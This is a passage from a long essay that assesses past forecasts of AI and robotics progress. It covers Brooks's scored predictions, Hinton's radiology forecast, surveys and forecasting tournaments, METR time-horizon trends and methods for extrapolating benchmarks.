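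He admits that he may not be impartial after 45 years in the field, and nobody else grades the list. Still, his record is more honest than most because anyone can check his grades against the original wording and disagree, as his critics have.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three people who built AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years. Neural networks had already caught up with people at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, and medical scans are also images.

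Brooks wrote in January 2025 that neural networks had not become better than radiologists within the five years Hinton forecast, and still had not. He said that radiologists were more in demand than ever, though he gave no staffing figures. He acknowledged that they use deep learning to spot things they would otherwise miss, so Hinton was right about the mechanism. But Hinton never said what the networks would be better at. If he meant finding one kind of abnormality in a fixed set of scans, the forecast may have come true on some test. Radiologists also have to deal with unusual cases, which Brooks thinks people handle by reasoning about causes.

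Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. A doctor in the United States needs about five years after medical school to qualify in radiology, so hospitals that stopped training in 2016 would have begun to run short in 2021, the year the forecast fell due. If the machines were late, hospitals could not have replaced the missing radiologists quickly. Continuing to train radiologists would have done much less harm if Hinton had been right. Stopping could be justified only by a very confident forecast that hospitals would be using the machines in time, but Hinton had forecast only what the machines would be able to do.

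People had made the same mistake about medicine five years earlier. When Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM talked of having a physician's assistant ready in as little as 18 months. Doctors and health executives asked Brooks whether their profession was finished, and he told them it would stay much the same.

### Why reliability, hardware and regulation slow things down

Brooks has a rule of thumb for the reliability offset introduced in the second section. After a laboratory demonstration, a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9 per cent of the time, and every further "nine" takes another ten years. He thinks real work needs four to six nines, which would take 20 to 40 years. He bases the rule on experience and offers no data set to back it, but his ten-year figure is not far from the seven to nine years implied for language models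 by the trend that Mertens and colleagues found.

A driverless car needs more nines than most machines, and it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that it has them. According to figures Brooks quotes, Americans drive almost nine billion miles a day and about 35,000 of them die on the roads each year, which is one death for roughly 94 million miles. Suppose a company's cars have killed nobody. To be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs about three times that distance without a death, or some 280 million miles. (If deaths came at the human rate, the chance of seeing none over three times the average gap is e^(−3), or 5 per cent.)

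By the end of 2024, the industry's autonomous vehicles had covered about 70 million miles in total. Waymo could now cover 280 million in about 70 weeks. At the 100 rides a week that Brooks says it was aiming for in late 2020, it would have needed more than 5,000 years, assuming about ten miles a ride. Less serious crashes are much more common and provide evidence sooner, but no demonstration drive could have answered the question in 2017.

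The difficult cases also vary, and nobody thought to prepare for many of them. Brooks describes a Waymo that pulled in behind a parked lorry surrounded by green cones and waited there for a long time. He suspects it would have managed better if the cones had been orange.

Hardware also slows adoption. A company can copy a program onto a million machines at almost no cost, but somebody has to build and maintain every car. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 3,000 the following February, while the United States has about 260 million. Robots won't get cheaper the way computers did. The first computer chips used currents far larger than they needed to represent a 1 or a 0, so engineers could halve them again and again. A robot's motors are already fairly close to the physical limits, so a motor half the size can't lift the same load.

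Hardware can still spread quickly when somebody wants it badly enough. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks made his list and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38 per cent a year. Brooks says this surprised him most.

Regulation slows deployment further, partly because the public forgives machines much less readily than people. In 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit the person and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. Cruise suspended its service soon afterwards and never recovered. Human drivers kill nearly a hundred Americans every day, but nobody proposes suspending human driving. Existing safety rules can also be unsuited to new machines. Factory robots must have a red button that cuts power to their motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the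 person who pressed the button.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that people tend to confuse.

| Process | Typical time, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Building up excitement about it | Months |
| Going from a well-engineered product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
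| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale |

Brooks gives Linux, which dates from 1991, as an example of how slowly even free software can be adopted. Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. But language models fit this timetable badly. The transformer paper appeared in 2017, and within six years the technology was a mass product. People could use it on computers and phones they already owned, and they could tolerate its mistakes, at least for casual use. Brooks's timetable seems to suit machines that move around among people much better than software that anyone can open in a browser.

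### Home and care robots as a live test

In his mid-2026 review, Brooks closed two more rows early, on parcel delivery and care for the elderly, explaining that there had been "no real visible progress" in most of the ten years he had allowed. He also wrote that his dates for a home robot, no earlier than 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one, were "in real danger, as there has been no lab demonstration". Here Brooks applies the strict version of the proven-mechanisms rule to a question that is still open.

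The dates he gave in 2018 left only four years between a laboratory demonstration and an expensive product, less than half the time his rule of thumb requires. By that rule, a demonstration tomorrow would not lead to a dependable home robot until the late 2030s.

His claim that there has been no demonstration depends on what he counts as one. In January 2026 he wrote that a few laboratories had shown robots helping elderly people with single tasks. By the summer he wanted a demonstration "that works again and again" and said none existed even for a single task. That standard is sensible for a care robot but closer to deployment than to a first proof. He also leaves out small four-legged robots, some of which can climb stairs, because their flailing legs are unsafe around children and they can do nothing useful once they arrive.

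A forecaster using the loose version would find most of the parts already on the list. Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner from the company Matic navigate houses very well but can't manage a step. Four-legged robots manage steps but can't open an ordinary door. Cardea, a wheeled robot that Brooks's group at MIT described in 2004, opened office doors with their existing handles and went through. Somebody may combine the parts suddenly, as with Go in 2014, so the lack of a laboratory demonstration is only modest evidence about the next few years.

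Brooks has much stronger evidence about products. He notes that today's humanoid robots have batteries that last minutes, can't get up after a fall, and are unsafe to stand near while walking. The companies' plans for putting them in homes rely on a person operating them remotely. One chief executive has nevertheless predicted humanoids in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled robots to warehouses. But in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, the founders of several humanoid companies also said that the field was overhyped, even though they had every reason to say otherwise.

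Brooks makes a stronger claim about robot hands. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he wrote that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He argues that companies are training their robots on the wrong data and mostly ignoring force and weight, which a robot has to control when it touches anything. Like the arguments of Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel, his is based on present methods, and a new way of training could overturn it. But he is more careful than they were, because he limits the claim to ten years and says that walking robots will stay unsafe "without new types of mechanical systems".

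Brooks's elderly-care forecast runs until the end of 2027, and his forecast for the first home-robot product until the end of 2029. If by then a robot on sale can enter an unfamiliar, cluttered house and climb its steps without remote control, so that the earlier dispute over remote assistants doesn't arise, Brooks will have been too pessimistic.

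## What scored surveys and tournaments show

Surveys and tournaments that score every answer, including the unremarkable ones, give a fairer picture of how often careful forecasters get AI wrong than famous cases like AlphaGo and the robotaxis that didn't arrive as predicted, which can't show an error rate.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It went to 1,634 people, and 352 replied. It covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at the computer game StarCraft. Each person saw four tasks chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one.

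AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to. Its forecasts are therefore about capability, and one can come true without anyone demonstrating it.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The rest gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but respondents who gave probabilities mostly expressed more doubt. The median respondent who gave dates thought a computer had an even chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5 per cent. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers and found that researchers gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance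 of being reached within ten years.

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the answers to the 2016 survey in February 2023, using only the half that asked for dates. He judged that laboratories had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, though another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives 0.19.

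He also tested whether the researchers' forecasts were too early or too late overall. Their score would have been 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Both are worse than their actual score, so the forecasts overall were not clearly too early or too late.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving all 32 milestones the same 31 per cent chance would also have scored 0.21, although only hindsight could have supplied that figure. Levermore tested whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first by shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks, and the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers had only a rough idea of the order.

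The forecasts were quite well calibrated. The one milestone given a chance above 90 per cent, poker, happened. So did three of the seven given at least 50 but less than 90 per cent, and six of the twenty given between 10 and 49 per cent. None of the four given less than 10 per cent happened.

The errors followed a pattern, however. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. All four misses among the seven likely milestones were in these slower areas: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

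### The same milestones ten years later

By the summer of 2026, ten years had passed, so a much fuller check was possible. Among the people who gave dates, the median forecast was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 milestones. The table sorts those 28, with the median number of years in brackets.

| Status in late 2026 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Met | Poker (3), grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects (4.5), sorting long lists (5), answering factual questions (5), translating as well as an amateur (7), a good school essay (7), transcribing speech (10), showing a filmed scene from a new angle (10), simple Python programs (10), open-ended questions (10), questions with no settled answer (10), explaining a game program's moves (10) |
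| Depends on how one reads the wording | Telephone banking (6), recognising an object after one picture (8), reading aloud like a voice actor (10), a Top 40 song (10), a convincing imitation of one singer's songs (10), all Atari games (10), any computer game after ten minutes' practice (10), translation learned only from subtitled films (10), working out the physical laws of a virtual world (10), a 5-kilometre race against the fastest runners (10) |
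| No convincing public demonstration | Angry Birds (4), half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice (5), StarCraft from a video of the screen (5), folding laundry like a shop worker (5.5), Go with no more practice games than a human champion (8.5), any LEGO set (10) |

The "met" row consists of Levermore's ten milestones plus translation and the essay. Translation qualifies easily, because the milestone required only the level of an unskilled bilingual and the best systems now match professional translators in many major languages. Levermore had marked the essay as unmet after a reader gave one by an earlier model "a 5 - maybe a 6", but he wrote in the comments on the LessWrong copy of his post that GPT-4 probably met it.

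Others could fill in the table differently. Levermore counted poker as met, and programs had beaten leading professionals by 2019, but the milestone was winning the World Series of Poker, which no program has entered. He counted Atari as unmet, although in 2020 a DeepMind program beat the human benchmark score on all 57 games of the standard set. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to the StarCraft milestone in 2019, when it was better than 99.8 per cent of ranked players, but it did not work from a video of the screen or beat the very best players.

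AI still has difficulty learning an unfamiliar game quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes agents playing the card game Slay the Spire 2 using software built for the game. They won six of ten games at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. The 2016 milestone requires only the level of a human novice after ten minutes, so these results don't show whether AI has met it.

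In 2016, researchers gave eight milestones at least even odds of being reached within about five and a half years. Ten years later, four still had no convincing public demonstration. This is probably because the respondents had just watched neural networks trained by trial and error master Atari games and Go, and assumed the same mechanism would soon work for other games and for robots. Like the car executives, they projected from a proven mechanism and were too early. Lost interest may also explain part of the delay in games, since nobody stands to gain much from building the world's best Angry Birds player. It explains the delay in laundry less well, because plenty of people would pay for a robot that folded it.

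The forecasts look reasonable on the total count. The ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 of the 32 milestones for people who gave probabilities, and 18 or 19 for people who gave dates, if the chance rises in a straight line between the dates. A strict count of the milestones reached so far gives 13, including one of the four with later medians, and a generous count gives about 25.

### Contest mathematics and new theorems

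That one later milestone is the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Researchers' median forecast was that a machine would match the best human entrants in 35 years, or 2051. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, well above the best human score that year. The questions had been public for almost a year, so a little caution about the score is sensible. The median was about 25 years too late. The result also came well before 2031, the year by which the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of success.

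The median forecast for machines proving theorems fit for top journals was 50 years, or 2066. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about how waves focus. Both results are fit for any leading journal. But the milestone also required a machine to do this "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed both of these problems decades earlier. The milestone is still open if those requirements are read strictly, though on a looser reading the median was 40 years too late.

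| Milestone | Median, giving dates | Median, both halves of the survey combined | Chance within ten years, giving probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 35 years | 33.8 years | 5% |
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 43.4 years | 5% |

In both cases, the researchers had no working method for reaching the goal in 2016. Leaving out undiscovered methods should harm forecasts most in such cases.

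### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a narrower and quicker test. In August 2021 he paid for forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of school math contest problems, and the MMLU exams.

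The best system in 2021 scored 6.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it was 50.3 per cent, thanks to Minerva, a Google model released on the day the forecasts fell due. On the MMLU benchmark they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. Video recognition improved slightly faster than forecast, while recognition of images subtly altered to fool the network improved more slowly, reaching 66.6 per cent against a forecast of 70.4.

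Steinhardt thought the forecasters had been too optimistic about MATH, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other forecasters' predictions. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below his median, and the best MMLU score was 86.4 per cent, somewhat above his median. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted.

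Two benchmarks are a small sample, and Steinhardt chose to take part after seeing how the first year went. He also suspects that effort matters. The experts who seemed so pessimistic to him in 2021 were talking informally in hallways, whereas by 2022 people were writing down numbers with a little money at stake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was larger and more formal than Steinhardt's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 80 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

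By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
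| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters expected much less than experts did. But a single advance in language models raised the scores on all four questions, so the errors in the table are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

The superforecasters had also been slow to react to new results. In the first round they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, apparently without having taken Minerva's 50 per cent into account. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. On a question from Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Metaculus recorded a score of 94.8 per cent at the start of 2025.

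The same forecasters were much too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They underestimated gains that a laboratory can make by training a better program and overestimated gains that require companies to finance and build plants.

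Experts were more hopeful than superforecasters about their own subject in all six of these cases, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls "overall performance parity". The experts' better results on AI are therefore weaker evidence of special insight than they seem.

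Individual forecasters of either kind did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's views about distant risks, so we can't use it to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to believe.

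### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Most worked or studied in AI, usually with five years' experience or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

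| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where a human expert scores 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
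| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, except for one serious underestimate on security contests. The forecasters expected unusually fast progress, which was about right for 2025, but their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half. They underestimated how quickly customers would pay for the technology, the opposite of the executives' mistake about driverless cars. A self-review on the blog Planned Obsolescence reported much the same pattern, with forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

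Some participants also gave a range they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the answer. About 87 per cent of these ranges contained the answer for the research and software benchmarks, but only 58 per cent did for revenue, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as wrong.

Another question shows how forecasters can overlook a second route to the same outcome. Forecasters were asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help somebody make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The median answer was 30 per cent, and OpenAI raised the rating. Its published rules allowed this if a model could either help an expert devise a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Many forecasters argued, apparently correctly, that models would not devise new threats, but they gave too little weight to help for beginners,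 which led to the higher rating.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 60 per cent chance by 2040, spread evenly, allows only about 6 per cent for the first year, so the proof came far sooner than most of the experts can have expected.

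The panel's forecasts of METR's measure went out of date even faster. In April and May 2026, the experts forecast the length of software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. In November, METR reported that these task lengths were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

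Forecasters have revised their longer-range views, though not by much each time. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Superforecasters now give a median of 2047 for AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming it arrives this century, and experts give 2050. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave 2060 for a system that could pass a long conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn one difficult Atari game. That is arguably an easier standard, so their expected date has moved earlier by at least 13 years.

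### Did these forecasters follow the rule?

A bad score counts against the proven-mechanisms rule only if the forecasters were using it, and most weren't, at least not strictly.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 didn't explain their dates for the milestones, but they did estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade under different conditions. AI Impacts reports median answers of 50 per cent less if conceptual insights had been half as frequent, 50 per cent less if computing costs had fallen only fivefold instead of twentyfold, and 40 per cent less if half as much effort had gone into training data. These researchers thought new ideas had mattered as much as cheaper chips. Anyone who believed that but projected only existing methods would have left out a large part of what they thought drove the field. The medians don't show how many did so.

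The written reasons from the 2022 tournament are more informative. When forecasting how much computing an image network would need, some teams assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 16 months. Others objected that the rapid gains so far would be "very hard to sustain", as quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Forecasters who expected a lower cost for the largest training run assumed that spending had levelled off at about $10 million, that useful text was running short, and that the Chinchilla result would discourage developers from building bigger models. The median superforecaster expected the largest run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI put it at $60 million in 2023.

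One argument for a late arrival of advanced AI was that the scaling laws might break down, so that researchers would need new breakthroughs. This argument closely matches the rule of forecasting only from proven mechanisms. But the opposing teams didn't rely on a new mechanism either, since they argued that the scaling laws would hold. The two sides mainly disagreed about how far a known method would improve. The superforecasters' misses on AI came largely from expecting too little of a mechanism that was already proven.

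Most respondents who explained their answers to the 2025 survey were extrapolating. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Part of their error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Their forecasts for security contests were also too low, but there they tended not to extrapolate, arguing instead that the tasks were hard or that laboratories would prefer not to publicise high scores.

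Forecasters overestimated the result on SWE-Bench Verified by reasoning from mechanisms. They expected 88 per cent because reasoning models suit programming and laboratories train specifically for this benchmark, both of which were true. On FrontierMath, forecasts changed after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 per cent. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 per cent below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10 per cent too high.

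Steinhardt's forecast for MATH comes closest to a proper test of the rule, because he published a list of mechanisms with the gain he expected from each and checked the forecast a year later. His figures, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of choosing among many attempted answers | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
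| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 4, but probably wouldn't happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training text of all kinds | Not on the list | 2 |

Most of the items on the list contributed roughly as much as he expected. He left out the extra text that normally comes with a larger model, and he hadn't considered that a new system could be worse than the old one in some ways. The first row is zero only because the forecast's rules excluded the data researchers used to train a better way to choose among answers, which was worth about 10 points.

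His list of proven mechanisms alone would have been too cautious, however. In July 2022 he wrote that it was easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points from these sources. The actual gain was about 19, and his median forecast was slightly higher. The rest of his forecast presumably came from his other method, looking at the overall trend without considering mechanisms.

The rule would also have improved some forecasts made without it. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for the next year's MMLU score was 72.5 per cent. Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing Google systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2 per cent. Anyone who had worked through the available methods would have had a minimum estimate above the crowd's median. The actual score was 86.4 per cent, far above both.

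His list covered less than a year, during which developers were mostly scaling up and refining methods he could name. The tournament's forecasters had to predict results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad almost three years ahead. By then laboratories had reasoning models, whose gains a forecaster relying only on proven mechanisms in October 2022 would not have projected.

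## Extrapolating measured trends

Steinhardt's successful forecast came partly from extending the overall trend, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat that method. Unlike a list of mechanisms, an extended trend allows for inventions that nobody can name.

Between 2019 and early 2025, developers made language models much larger, trained them to follow instructions, got them to write out their reasoning, and trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Nobody in 2019 had listed all four developments, yet all four raised the scores used to fit trend lines. The slope of a trend line therefore already includes the effects of such inventions, averaged over good and bad years. Extrapolating it assumes that inventions will keep coming at about the same rate, which may be wrong. But basing a central forecast only on proven mechanisms assumes that useful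 invention stops on the day of the forecast, which is less plausible.

### A random walk with drift

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several kinds of trend on the price records of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They repeatedly forecast prices using only the data up to some past year, then compared the forecasts with the actual prices. The most accurate rule predicted a product's price from the total amount produced to date. A plain exponential trend over time was almost as accurate.

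Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, then worked out how large the errors should be when such a trend is extrapolated. Let y be the logarithm of the price or other measure that is improving. In their model, a random walk with drift, y changes each year by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. A forecast τ years ahead therefore has two sources of error.

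1. The shocks of the next τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance (the square of the standard deviation).
2. The estimated drift is itself off, with variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies it by τ, so this contributes K²τ²/m.

If the shocks are independent, the total is

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Suppose a component costs 100 dollars, its price has fallen by about 10 per cent a year for 20 years, and K is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 35 dollars. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58 on the logarithmic scale. A 95 per cent range runs from about 11 dollars to 109, so even a steady 20-year record can't quite rule out a decade with no fall in price. With five years of records, the range widens to between 7 and 174 dollars.

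The second term overtakes the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. (Real errors also tend to be wider than the formula gives, since Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years bunch together.)

### METR's time horizons

The most widely used trend in AI comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

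Twenty months at that pace is 2.9 doublings, which would lengthen a one-hour horizon to roughly seven hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. The old trend would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, so its forecast was about 13 months too late.

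The forecast missed by 1.9 doublings. In seven-month steps, the record was about ten steps long and the forecast reached 2.9 steps ahead. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the miss is a two-standard-deviation error if K, the size of the random variation in growth, was half a doubling per step, and a four-standard-deviation error if K was a quarter. METR's points lay close to a straight line, which suggests that K was fairly small, so a change in the underlying growth rate is a more likely explanation than chance.

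The comparison is rough, though, mainly because METR changed the tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares results for seven models that METR measured on both its original task set and the one it introduced in January 2026. One doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Switching sets could therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to under six months with no change in the models.

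The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to see how much this matters. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. It might move more if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test. So the 27 hours deserves much less trust than the doubling time. A 2.3-fold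 error in one of the two figures would not explain an almost fourfold gap, although errors in both might.

Other estimates show the pace increasing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. An early 2026 article, *METR Time Horizons*, put the latest rate at about tenfold a year.

| Period | Doubling time |
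|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | About 7 months |
| 2024 | About 6 months |
| January to August 2025 | About 4.5 months |
| Early 2026 | About 3.5 months |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

When a trend speeds up, the assumption of constant drift fails and forecasts all err in the same direction. Using only recent data can reduce this bias, but it makes the estimate noisier. Estimating the trend from two seven-month steps of history instead of ten would nearly double the variance of the 2025 forecast. The formula doesn't determine which record to use, so forecasters have to choose between a long one that may be out of date and a short one that may reflect chance.

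The speed-up does not seem to be an artifact of measuring difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so models could progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks quite easily. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, though it is the same tenfold increase. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the fast progress since then came in the harder range.

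Reasoning from mechanisms did not always predict better than extrapolating trends. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, based on developers greatly scaling up trial-and-error training, and thought this might bring eight-hour horizons by August. The actual horizons that month were much closer to the old trend, which gives about an hour and a half.

### Joining benchmarks together

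Most benchmarks can't supply a long trend because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model m has a single capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, such that

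score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. The researchers set WinoGrande, the larger successor to the Winograd schemas, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, which predicts a score of 83 per cent on WinoGrande; the model actually scored 87.5 per cent. Because the benchmarks overlap, models from 2020 and 2025 can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

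On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.67. The yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released by OpenAI in 2025. The series is close to a straight line, even though it has no built-in assumption about time or computing power.

The published scores allow a crude backtest, a forecast from an earlier date using only the data available then. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and the best model of June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.81. A line through those two points reaches 2.00 by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 2.65. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion to METR's measure, a score of 2.00 corresponds to tasks of about 16 minutes and 2.65 to tasks of about three hours.

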